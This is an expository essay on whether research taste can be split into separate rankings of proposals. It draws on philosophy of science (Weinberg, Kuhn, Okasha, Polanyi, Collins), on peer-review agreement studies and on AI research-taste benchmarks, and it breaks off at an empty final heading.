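# Whether research taste can be split into separate rankings of proposals

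## What research taste decides, and what splitting it would mean

Research taste is the judgment of what to investigate, which experiments to run, and when to persist with a line of work or stop. Scientists often describe it as an instinct that experienced researchers have and beginners lack. AI companies have recently taken a practical interest in it because AI systems can already carry out a well-specified experiment, so people's remaining work is increasingly to decide which experiment to specify.

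One way to hand over the deciding as well would be to write down every option and score it. A *proposal* here is a description of a possible project or experiment, written before anyone carries it out. If a judge could score proposals one at a time, and the highest score reliably marked the best thing to do next, research taste would come down to a series of small gradings. Whether it does is harder to answer than it looks, because "splitting" the judgment can mean at least three different things.

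### A small team with forty hours left

Suppose that three researchers share one graphics processor and have 40 hours of its time left to spend. (The figure is realistic for a small study. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of research taste in AI systems, allowed 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for training AI models, for each attempt at a task.)

The team trains small language models. One of its projects, which tests whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training text improves the model, is half done. It has used 10 of its planned 20 hours on two runs, and neither showed any gain. The team also has three new proposals, which would take 20 hours each. The reordering project would show the model the best documents last, and the weighting project would show it the best documents more than once. The preference project, which is unrelated to the other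 two, would train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer. Forty hours is enough for two new projects, or for one new project and the rest of the duplicates project with 10 hours left over.

The team has to decide what to start while knowing very little. Olah (2021) points out in *Research Taste Exercises* that a real test of a research idea often takes months, so researchers get feedback on how well they choose only a few times a year.

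It also has to decide whether to persist with the duplicates project. Two flat results could mean that duplicates do no harm, or that a bug in the removal program left most of them in place. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AI systems AlexNet and GPT-3, described this problem in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A researcher who always trusts the data will sometimes drop a correct idea because of an unnoticed bug, and so needs some other basis for deciding whether to keep debugging.

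At some point the team may also have to abandon the project, which is hard. The first failure of taste on Olah's list is attachment to one direction and to the effort already spent on it. Olah suggests setting aside a week or two, every year or two, to list the most promising alternatives and ask which one you would choose if you were starting from scratch. Abandoning a promising project is harder to recognize as a mistake than losing 10 hours to a failing one, because the team may never learn what it missed.

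### How much the term covers

Olah uses "research taste" to mean, roughly, the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), uses it more broadly, for all the intuitions and judgments that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. These decisions include which problem to choose, whether an odd result is a clue or noise, whether an experiment will distinguish between two explanations, and which finding to make central in the write-up. Nanda traces taste to quick intuition, explicit knowledge of the field, a picture of what matters in it, and enough conviction to get through setbacks. Talent helps, but Nanda thinks people mostly learn taste.

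Researchers learn some parts of research taste much faster than others. An experiment on the team's processor gives an answer in hours or days, but it may take months to find out whether the team should have studied duplicates at all. Nanda therefore expects judgment about experiments to mature well before judgment about problems, even though the two draw on many of the same abilities.

Jaffe and Sherburn make the same division. Their definition of taste includes picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but their benchmark supplies the problem and measures only the rest. They express the measurement as a saving in computing time. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach some score and a model needs 20, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste. That would be a sensible way to grade whoever runs the duplicates project once the team has committed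 to it, but it doesn't measure whether the team should have been modelling preferences instead.

### Three ways to split the judgment

*Independent scoring* means scoring each proposal without looking at the others. Research taste has *separability across candidates* if the team can find its best choice by scoring each proposal independently and picking the one with the highest score (or the top two, if it can pursue two).

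Suppose the reordering and weighting projects each have a 50 percent chance of working and the preference project has a 40 percent chance. If the team wants the most successes on average from two projects, it should choose reordering and weighting, and separate scores are enough to show that. But if it needs one solid result before a funding review, and a second would add little, it also has to consider how the projects' outcomes are related. Reordering and weighting depend on the same program for grading documents, so they succeed or fail together, and running both gives only a 50 percent chance of a result. Running reordering with the preference project gives a 70 percent chance if their outcomes are independent, because the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. The team should therefore include the lowest-scoring proposal, which it could not have worked out by judging each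 proposal on its own.

The team could also get to 70 percent by running reordering first and turning to the preference project if it fails. But that works only because a failure in reordering lowers the score of weighting, a project nobody has tried. Under independent scoring, one project's result can't change another's score.

Splitting research taste into separate rankings still lets a project's own past affect its score. If each success is worth 60 processor hours and these values add up, a crude score is the chance of success times 60, minus the hours still needed. Reordering scores 30 − 20 = 10. The duplicates project, if it also began with a 50 percent chance, scored the same at the outset. Halfway through, with 10 hours left, it would score 20 if the team had learned nothing. But if two flat runs lower the chance of success to one in five, the score drops to 12 − 10 = 2, and the team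 should start something new. The project's past affects this score through the hours left and the chance of success, but the 10 hours already used are not counted as a loss to recover.

*Project state* is everything learned so far about one project that bears on its future value. An *index policy* is a rule that computes one number per project from that project's own state and always selects the project with the highest number. *The Gittins Index*, a tutorial by Scully and Terenin (2025), covers the best-known number of this kind. Roughly, a project's Gittins index is the guaranteed payoff that would leave a decision-maker indifferent between taking it and continuing the project. Each new result changes only the number of the project that produced it, but this holds only if the projects are independent, and reordering and weighting are not. When projects are independent, a team can take full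 account of each project's history and still compare projects by separate scores.

*Separability from history* holds if a judge who has only a written record of the project chooses as well as one who lived through it. Suppose the team's log gives only the settings and final result of both runs. A careful outsider who reads it puts the duplicates project's chance of success at one in five. The researcher who sat through the second run remembers that it crashed overnight, and that after the restart the program may have been reading the old, uncleaned text. Nobody wrote this down because it didn't seem important at the time. This researcher puts the chance of success at 45 percent, which raises the score to 27 − 10 = 17 and makes the project the team's best option. If the researcher's suspicion is right, separability from history fails here, but separability across candidates still holds, because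 separate scores lead to the right choice as long as they come from the person who was there.

The reverse is also possible. If the team has a perfect log but needs only one result, and reordering and weighting both depend on the same grading program, any competent stranger can take over the choice, but only by considering the proposals together.

*Separability from execution* holds if someone who does not carry out the experiments chooses as well as someone who does. It differs from separability from history, though the two are easy to confuse because the person who remembers a crash is usually the person who was running the code. An adviser who has come to every meeting since the project began but has never touched the code has the history without the execution. Jaffe and Sherburn put an AI model in roughly this position. The model under test, called the Researcher, stays with the project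 from the first experiment to the last and describes each experiment at a high level. A separate AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and sends back a report. The Researcher can watch the measurements come in and can cancel a run, but it cannot see the code or run an experiment itself. Taste would be separable from execution but not from history if such a Researcher chose as well as one who also wrote the code, while a stranger with only the reports chose worse.

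In the opposite combination, a new engineer takes over the duplicates project with a log so complete that the engineer, the veteran and a manager in another building would all make the same choice on the day of the handover. Within a week of running experiments, the engineer has noticed that results vary even when nobody has changed a setting, and has stopped trusting small gains. The manager, who receives one averaged figure per run, still trusts them. Doing the work has changed the engineer's judgment, even though the log was enough for all three at the handover.

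### Rankings or skill

Some researchers think that directing research comes down to a series of rankings. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, call the day-to-day work "largely a chain of these next-step decisions". On that view, directing research well requires only picking the best available step each time. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, treat such judging as a core research skill, because some proposals are far more important or tractable than others and a poor first direction can waste a lot of time. They suggest that a model able to predict experts' verdicts could stand in for researchers' feedback. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) draws on David Hume to argue that taste is not just private preference, because a standard can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified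 judges. It uses citations as a signal of the scientific community's verdict. Working scientists already do something similar to ranking proposals. In the first of Olah's exercises, a researcher writes down a list of ideas and has a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10. This is a simple form of independent scoring, though Olah offers it as a quick and noisy substitute for trying the ideas out.

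Others hold that ranking proposals is only the visible part of a skill that people acquire by doing research. Olah partly shares this view. He warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before getting one's hands dirty, and says that taste takes "research intimacy" as well as theory. Much of what a researcher gains that way may be *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued of skill in general. Sutskever gives a similar answer to the debugging problem in the interview with Patel. He says that when experiments contradict an idea, a researcher is sustained by a "top-down belief" that something like it has to work, and he rests that belief on beauty, simplicity and a correct reading of how the brain works. An outsider with the duplicates log has no such belief and will probably stop at the two flat runs. The belief may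 be wrong. Nanda warns that researchers tend to acquire conviction well before they acquire accurate intuitions, and stubbornness and foresight presumably feel much the same to the person who has them. But the position only requires skilled judges to be right more often than an outsider using a scoresheet.

The answer matters for how people delegate AI research, since Anthropic counts research taste among the things humans still do better. If rankings are enough, people could delegate even taste to bounded tools that each score a proposal and then stop, much as Eric Drexler has proposed building advanced AI out of separate services. If taste depends on history or on execution, delegating it means building a system that carries a project through weeks of work and decides when to keep going against the evidence, and that system would probably be harder to oversee.

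## Writing down the criteria and the proposals

Before anyone can score a proposal, someone has to decide what the score should measure. *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (Weinberg, 1963) was an early attempt to write this down. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, mainly wanted to know how a government should divide its money between fields of science. But he thought individual scientists face the same kind of choice, and he called the sum of a scientist's decisions about what to do and what not to do "his scientific taste".

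### Weinberg's five criteria

Two of Weinberg's criteria are internal, meaning they concern how well scientists can do the work: whether the field is ripe for exploitation, and whether its people are competent. The other three are external, and concern why anyone should want the work done. Technological merit is usefulness for a technology that is itself worth having. Social merit is relevance to human welfare and values, among which Weinberg counts international cooperation and, with some discomfort about how to measure it, national prestige. He has to define scientific merit himself, and says that, other things being equal, the field with the most scientific merit is the one that does most to illuminate the fields around it.

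Weinberg thought the external criteria mattered more, and that specialists were badly placed to apply them. A panel of high-energy physicists knows who does good high-energy physics, but its members share an enthusiasm for the field, so they always recommend more money for it. He wanted scientists from neighbouring fields on every panel.

He then graded five fields. Molecular biology got the highest marks for ripeness and competence, and an A+ for scientific merit because so much of biology depended on it. He thought high-energy physics had the best people and plenty for them to do, but he rated it poorly on all three external criteria. Nuclear energy, his own field, deserved strong support for its technological and social merit, despite very low marks for its people and its bearing on other sciences, though he admitted he was biased. He considered behavioural scientists able but thought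 most didn't see how to attack their important problems, and he found manned space flight too remote from both human affairs and the rest of science.

Weinberg never wrote down how to get from the grades to a decision, such as how much competence makes up for a lack of scientific merit. Cost isn't one of his criteria, yet he says the low grades of high-energy physics would not have bothered him if the field had been cheap. He was also happy for society to support science with no external merit, as long as it was ripe, competent and small.

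Agreement on the criteria did not produce agreement on the grades. In Weisskopf and Weinberg (1964), *Two open letters*, the physicist Victor Weisskopf accepts all three external criteria and is willing to accept the sharper definition of scientific merit, but rejects Weinberg's verdict on high-energy physics. They disagreed partly because judging scientific merit requires a forecast. High-energy physicists told Weinberg that their strange particles would eventually teach everyone a good deal about the rest of physics. Weinberg conceded that when Purcell and Bloch discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, nobody could have guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules.

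### Shared values, different weights

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, described a similar situation in the choice between rival theories. *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (Kuhn, 1977) lists five standards that scientists share. A good theory is accurate, consistent with itself and with related accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning it leads to new findings. Choosing a theory differs from choosing a project, but fruitfulness is close to what research taste is supposed to detect.

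Kuhn fully accepts these standards but points out that they are imprecise and often conflict. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the rough pattern of planetary motion. But working out where a planet would be on a given night, which was what astronomers actually did, took about as much labour in either system. Even a chemist who simply wanted the more accurate theory had to decide where accuracy mattered more, because the oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do.

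The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks the imprecision of the criteria is the lesser problem. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), he suggests splitting a vague criterion, so that "simplicity" becomes two criteria, mathematical economy and ease of calculation. Each is clear enough, but someone has to decide how much each should count.

Kuhn's conclusion that there is no neutral algorithm for theory choice is about these weights. A scientist could still have a formula, but Kuhn meant that many formulas are defensible and that nothing scientists have in common picks out one of them. As Boyer-Kassem (2026) puts it in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, different choices can then be equally rational. This would be a fairly mild result for research taste, because each of the three researchers with 40 hours of processor time could have a perfectly good scoresheet, even though their scoresheets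 might differ.

### How three rankings can go in a circle

Okasha raised the more worrying possibility that no acceptable formula exists. He took the idea from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 studied how a society could combine its members' rankings of options into a single ranking. Okasha treated each criterion like a voter.

Suppose the team ranks its three new proposals on two of Weinberg's internal criteria and one external one. The team could start the reordering project tomorrow, but the preference project needs data that nobody has collected. One member has built a weighting scheme before, but nobody on the team has worked on the order of documents. A result about preferences would matter to the most people outside the team.

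| Rank | Ripeness | Competence | Scientific merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Reordering | Weighting | Preference |
| 2nd | Weighting | Preference | Reordering |
| 3rd | Preference | Reordering | Weighting |

Suppose the team compares the projects two at a time and prefers whichever ranks higher on most of the criteria. Reordering beats weighting on ripeness and merit, and weighting beats preference on ripeness and competence. But preference beats reordering on competence and merit. So whichever project the team picks, another ranks higher on two of the three criteria.

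Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. In Okasha's version, we want a rule that takes a ranking from each criterion and produces one overall ranking. It should satisfy four conditions:

1. The rule works whatever the separate rankings happen to be.
2. If every criterion puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
3. The overall order of A and B depends only on how the criteria rank A against B, and not on where they put some third option.
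4. No single criterion always gets its way.

With three or more options, no rule satisfies all four. (Majority voting fails because a circle isn't a ranking.)

Okasha reports very similar impossibility results for methods that pick only a winner instead of producing a full ranking, if those methods have to meet some reasonable conditions of their own. The team could instead drop the fourth condition, rank by scientific merit alone, and use the other criteria only to break ties. That is consistent, but then a tiny difference in estimated merit, which may well be noise, outweighs any difference in competence. Okasha makes the same complaint about always preferring the theory that fits the data best.

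### Scores on a common scale

Okasha adapts a better solution from the economist Amartya Sen. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. Suppose the team instead scores each proposal out of ten on each criterion, keeping the same order within each column.

| Project | Ripeness | Competence | Merit | Sum | Sum with merit doubled | Sum with competence doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
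| Reordering | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 | 25 | 23 |
| Weighting | 7 | 8 | 2 | 17 | 19 | 25 |
| Preference | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 24 |

The ranking is no longer circular. Reordering wins with 19 points, and that total doesn't depend on which other proposals are in the table. So Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent independent scoring, provided that judges can give scores of this kind.

This is quite a strong proviso, because the numbers must also be comparable across criteria, so that a point of merit is equivalent to a definite amount of competence. If nothing settles how much, the team is equally entitled to double all the merit scores, which makes the preference project win, or all the competence scores, which makes weighting win. Sen's analysis, as Okasha presents it, shows more generally that measuring the gaps within each criterion does not avoid the impossibility unless some comparison between criteria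 is also possible.

If every scale has a true zero and no negative scores, the team can multiply scores instead of adding them. The products are 216 for reordering, 112 for weighting and 162 for preference. Doubling every merit score doubles all three products and doesn't change their order, so the team no longer needs an exchange rate between points. Okasha's main example of a rule that avoids the impossibility also uses multiplication. Bayesians rank theories by prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Both factors are probabilities, so the numbers are already meaningful. The team would still have to decide how much each criterion matters, because exponents act as weights in a product. If it cares more about merit, it could square the merit scores before multiplying, and the preference project would then beat reordering by 1,458 to 1,296.

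Philosophers disagree about how easy these comparisons are to make. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* avoids Arrow's result by grading every criterion on the same verbal scale, much as Weinberg did with his A+. Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, doubts that the extra information is available when the options are scientific theories. Projects may be an easier case than theories, since people can often express what they want from a project in a single unit. The crude score for the duplicates project, for example, stated everything in processor hours. Somebody had already decided that a success was worth 60 hours, and that number took the place of weights.

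Okasha accepts that avoiding Arrow's theorem brings back Kuhn's problem, which is that many formulas are acceptable and there is no neutral way to choose among them. A list of criteria doesn't determine their weights. Still, a person who can't state their weights may reveal them through their choices. Given the scores in the table, anyone who adds up weighted scores and prefers the preference project to reordering must give ripeness less than a third of the total weight. A few dozen such choices would narrow the weights considerably. That would be enough to write down a researcher's taste if the scores included everything the researcher was responding to.

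### Polanyi's argument that problems resist statement

Polanyi, who was a physical chemist before he turned to philosophy, thought that no one could ever write down the method by which scientists find problems worth working on. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) says that no rules account for how a good idea for starting an inquiry comes about. He did accept criteria for judging contributions to science, and *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) says they should be plausible, scientifically valuable and original. It also allows for trade-offs, so that physics makes up for its dull subject matter by being accurate and wide in scope, and biology makes up for its inaccuracy by being about living things.

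Polanyi argues first that science advances by steps nobody can predict. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme and could not answer a question about the technical uses of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. He also argues that attempts to plan science achieve little. Later in 1945 the body that funded British universities asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi helped to compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. It recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, and although he was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, nobody there ever told him about it. He concluded that no central authority can improve on scientists' own choices. A narrower conclusion seems safer, because the committees were listing subjects rather than comparing worked-out proposals, and Polanyi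 had opposed the exercise from the start.

The argument that bears directly on written proposals is in his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), in a passage that Rekveld reproduces in *more Meno*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Research can succeed only if it starts from a good problem.
2. To see a problem is to sense that some things which nobody yet understands hang together in a hidden way. The problem is good if they really do.
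3. Suppose people could clearly state everything they know. Then either you could state what you were looking for, in which case you would already have it, or you couldn't, in which case you would have no idea where to look. (This is the paradox in Plato's dialogue *Meno*.)
4. But scientists do find good problems, and solve them.
5. So scientists know important things that they cannot state.

If this is right, a proposal can never contain everything that justified making it. Polanyi adds in *The Republic of Science* that scientists pass on their method as an art, from master to apprentice.

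The third step is the weak one. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, a reply in a philosophy journal, argues that the paradox dissolves quite easily without any appeal to tacit knowledge. After all, you can often say exactly what would count as a solution without having one. The team can write "find an order of documents that cuts the model's error by two percent" and check any candidate against that sentence. It can also state partial confidence, such as a 40 percent chance of success, which is neither knowledge nor ignorance. Polanyi could answer that describing the target doesn't explain why the researcher thinks it is within reach when a hundred others aren't. I think that is the better version of his point, but it is now a psychological claim that the grounds for such hunches are hard to put into words, and the paradox doesn't prove that claim.

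Polanyi offered a psychological account of why this happens in *Reviews of Modern Physics*. He wrote that when people attend to one thing by relying on others, they can say what they are attending to but are unsure, or quite ignorant, of what they are relying on. An experienced researcher who finds a proposal unpromising would be relying on hundreds of past experiments without having any of them in mind.

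### What written instructions left out

The sociologist Harry Collins studied the knowledge that scientists pass on without spelling it out. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he began in 1970 with a research group that was trying to copy a new type of laser. A physicist later told him that helium-neon lasers take so much patience to line up that "you would never believe" they worked unless you already knew. So a builder also needed to know that somebody had succeeded.

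Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, follows a harder case. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about 20 years a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but until the summer of 1999 no Western laboratory had got above about 50 million. In three weeks, a group at Glasgow tried 20 ways of suspending a Russian crystal and reached only 20 million. The group passed 100 million in June 1999, after a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, came to work in its laboratory for a second time.

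The Russians had not kept the method secret. Their book mentions that a fatty film, such as pork fat, matters where the thread touches the crystal. But it couldn't convey how much fat to use, and Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. He used fine silk where the Glasgow group had used piano wire, hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, and accepted a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time. Above all, he was patient. When several runs in a morning gave the same Q, the Glasgow group had tended to accept it as the crystal's true value, but Chekhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

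Most of this is skill at doing experiments, which doesn't imply that choosing them requires equally elusive knowledge. The patience does matter for choosing, because deciding whether to continue depends largely on recognizing when a disappointing number is probably the apparatus's fault.

### Being unable to say why

If Polanyi and Collins are right, good researchers often can't state their grounds, but they may still be able to give a score. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing huge amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find nothing wrong with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating, and Polanyi thinks they missed nothing. They couldn't explain their verdict, but anyone could have written it down as a zero. At Glasgow, a researcher told Collins that one run had probably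 had slightly too little grease, and that there was "a feel" for the right amount. That is also a judgment on a scale, but he made it after seeing a disappointing Q, so it doesn't show that he could have predicted it.

A learner doesn't need the reasons either. Collins points out that people speak their native language grammatically without knowing how they do it, and that children learn to do this from other speakers. Polanyi's apprentices learn from a master who can't state the rules. A statistical model might likewise learn from many proposals labeled with verdicts, as people who train judges on citations hope. So Polanyi's conclusion, even if true, rules out a complete rulebook for research taste but not scoring or learning from examples.

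But an apprentice watches the master work, whereas a judge of proposals sees only the text. Suppose two laboratories submit word-for-word identical proposals to repeat the sapphire measurement, and Chekhov has visited one of them. The visited laboratory has a 60 percent chance of success, the other has a 20 percent chance, and the funder gets equally many proposals of each kind. A judge who sees only the text can do no better than give both 40 percent. If the money could otherwise go to a project with a 45 percent chance, that judge will always reject the sapphire proposals and succeed 45 percent of the time. Someone who knew about the visit would fund the visited laboratory when it applied and the alternative otherwise, and succeed 52.5 percent of the time. No amount of training on such texts would raise the first judge's success rate to that level.

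Weinberg's internal criteria, ripeness and competence, are especially vulnerable to this problem. He says only experts who know the field intimately and the people in it personally can judge them.

A fuller proposal would help, but how much depends on why the information was missing. Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge: what people conceal or have no room to print, what they don't realize others need, what they can only show, what they don't notice they know, and what perhaps no one could spell out. He found none of the last kind passing between Moscow and Glasgow. As an easy improvement, he also proposes that papers report how hard a result was to get, by giving the number of months it took, the number of failed runs, and the number of runs a new sample still needs. Proposals could include the same figures for similar work.

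Omissions are harder to deal with when neither side knows what to mention or ask. The Russians' book did contain a diagram of a crystal hanging on a very short thread, but Collins remarks that a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing.

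## Scoring proposals alone or side by side, and whether judges agree

One way to test judges' scores of written proposals is to give the same proposal to several judges, or to show it to one judge next to different rivals, and see whether the score changes. Agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since judges can share a mistake, or that they predict results. But if two judges rank the same two proposals in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong or they want different things.

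### What each scoring format assumes

The simplest format is a rating, say from 1 to 5, for one proposal. The scoring is independent only if the judge would have given the same rating whatever other proposals were under review. Rating 20 proposals takes only 20 judgments, but comparing ratings from different judges assumes they use the scale the same way. Suppose two judges both think the reordering project deserves half a point more than the weighting project, but one judge rates everything a point lower than the other. If the harsher judge rates reordering and the more lenient judge rates weighting, weighting comes out half a point ahead.

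In a pairwise comparison, one judge looks at both proposals and picks the better one, so the judge's severity doesn't affect the result. But 20 proposals make 190 pairs, and a choice alone doesn't show how far apart two proposals are. Pairwise choices can also form a cycle, as they did when the team compared its three projects by majority of criteria.

A tournament turns pairwise choices back into numbers, usually by the Elo system, which was invented for chess players. Every proposal starts with the same rating R. The system then predicts that A beats B with probability

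1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means a 64 percent chance of winning. After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (result − prediction), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. With K at 32, the winner between two equally rated proposals gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

Elo assumes that one number per proposal explains every comparison. If reordering beats weighting 64 percent of the time and weighting beats the preference project 64 percent of the time, reordering should beat the preference project 76 percent of the time. The circular case breaks this assumption. Each project always beats one rival and always loses to the other, so all three end up with about the same rating. Elo then gives each project about a 50 percent chance of winning any match, even though the same project wins that match every time.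 An Elo rating also depends on the other entrants, so it can show that a proposal is better than its rivals but not whether any of them is good.

### How far grant reviewers agree

Most of the evidence on ratings comes from funders, who routinely ask several people to score the same application. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published a simulation of review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research in the United States. They studied 43 reviewers' scores and written critiques of 25 applications, and found no agreement between reviewers of the same application. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier says the team was surprised that individual reviewers were very consistent but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Pairwise comparisons would remove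 some of the disagreement caused by such differences in severity, but reviewers would still disagree to some extent, because their written critiques also differed about quality.

NIH reviewers normally meet in panels to discuss applications. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured how discussion affects agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. So discussion increased agreement only within panels.

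Every application in Pier's study was good enough to have eventually won funding, so the study doesn't show that reviewers can't tell applications apart at all. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee explain in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* how such a narrow range of quality can lower reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. Suppose those differences contribute 4 units of variance and disagreement between reviewers contributes 6, so reliability is 0.4. The best proposals differ much less from each other, so among them the differences might contribute only half a unit while disagreement stays at 6. Reliability would then drop to 0.08, even though the reviewers are no worse at their job.

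Erosheva and colleagues found this pattern in 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers who never met. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.37 or 0.43 across all applications, depending on the method of estimation. It was low among the top applications, where several estimates were zero.

Estimates from other funders vary a great deal. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 for medical research, but also one of 0.80 from a study that modelled more of the review process. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found good agreement on 24,897 applications for European research funding. Three raters typically fell within about 5 points of each other's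 average on a 100-point scale. (This is less impressive if most applications get similar marks, because raters who can't tell them apart would then be close as well.)

Choosing reviewers more carefully would probably not reduce disagreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders to test whether disagreement depended on factors such as the reviewers' experience, their expertise or the research area. They found several associations, but most were small.

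### Why the best proposals are the hardest to agree on

Judges agree least about the top-ranked proposals, which matter most to a team choosing its next project. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* counted how often two reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. They agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones, and pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

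The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice run a larger test with finished papers, which ought to be easier to judge than proposals because their results are known. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with a tenth of the submissions to what was by then a much larger conference, without telling the committees which papers had a duplicate. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports both sets of results.

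| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had accepted at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The random figure for 2021 assumes two committees that each accept papers at random at the conference's acceptance rate of 22.7 percent. They would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 percent, of papers. The real committees disagreed less than this, but about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again.

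Many of these disagreements were mild. Disagreement fell to 16 percent when Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases where one committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way. They also showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48 percent of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45 percent, the chair stood by the original decision, and in the other 7 percent, the chair thought the other committee was right.

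The choice of papers for a talk or other special billing was far more arbitrary. One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists, which is 8 percent better than chance. The organizers consider wide appeal in these choices, which may add to the disagreement. Still, these choices resemble the team's problem more closely than decisions to accept or reject do, since the team wants the best one or two proposals rather than the best quarter.

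Judges can disagree even when they know the work well. The 2021 chairs also asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, and the co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time. They had done the research, so they presumably would have learned little from a fuller text.

### Discussion and confidence

Baig and colleagues faced these issues when they built TASTE, Anthropic's August 2026 benchmark of judgments about AI safety proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write three proposals for each of 45 research questions, 135 in total. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores.

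The design avoids the trap of the NIH panels, because it checks a researcher's preferences against those of the pair that took no part in the conversation. For proposals on the same question, agreement depended on how confident the researcher said they were:

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
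| All together | 53% | 49% |

The experts' first impressions were little better than chance, which is 50 percent, at predicting what other experts would prefer. Baig and colleagues report that discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement from 53 to 68 percent. The table shows that discussion alone did not raise agreement overall. It helped only where researchers were confident afterwards, and the 68 percent is based on about 60 comparisons. Averaging two confident partners' scores from before the discussion gave 57 percent, so the discussion seems to have done more than cancel out random errors.

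For the benchmark, they kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Estimated agreement was 77 percent on the 85 pairs where the other researchers' scores weren't tied.

That is much better than 53 percent, but largely because the close calls were excluded. The estimate also depends heavily on a few proposals and people. One researcher supplied the correct answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, and the estimate falls to about 70 percent without the four most common proposals.

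### One judge for both proposals, or one for each

Most pairs in TASTE combine proposals written for different questions, and often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both. So for each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from the researchers who had rated it in the other discussion pair. The 77 percent therefore approximates the agreement you would get if a different person scored each proposal and you picked the one with the higher score. When they counted only researchers who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent, but only 50 of the 92 pairs had such a researcher.

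Splitting the work between people probably lowers the score somewhat, because different people use the 1-to-5 scale differently, and the benchmark's creators think this makes 77 percent a slight underestimate. But the six-point gap between these figures doesn't reliably measure this effect, because they cover different sets of pairs and, with only 50 pairs, sampling error alone is around five points.

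Neither figure can show how judges score a proposal they see alone, because every researcher saw three proposals at once and ranked them as well as scoring them. A proper test of independent scoring would show the same proposal alone to some researchers and beside various rivals to others, then compare the scores. TASTE does show, more narrowly, that when one expert is confident that a proposal is much better than another, the scores from other researchers who each score one of the two will usually put them in the same order.

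### Models judging alone and in pairs

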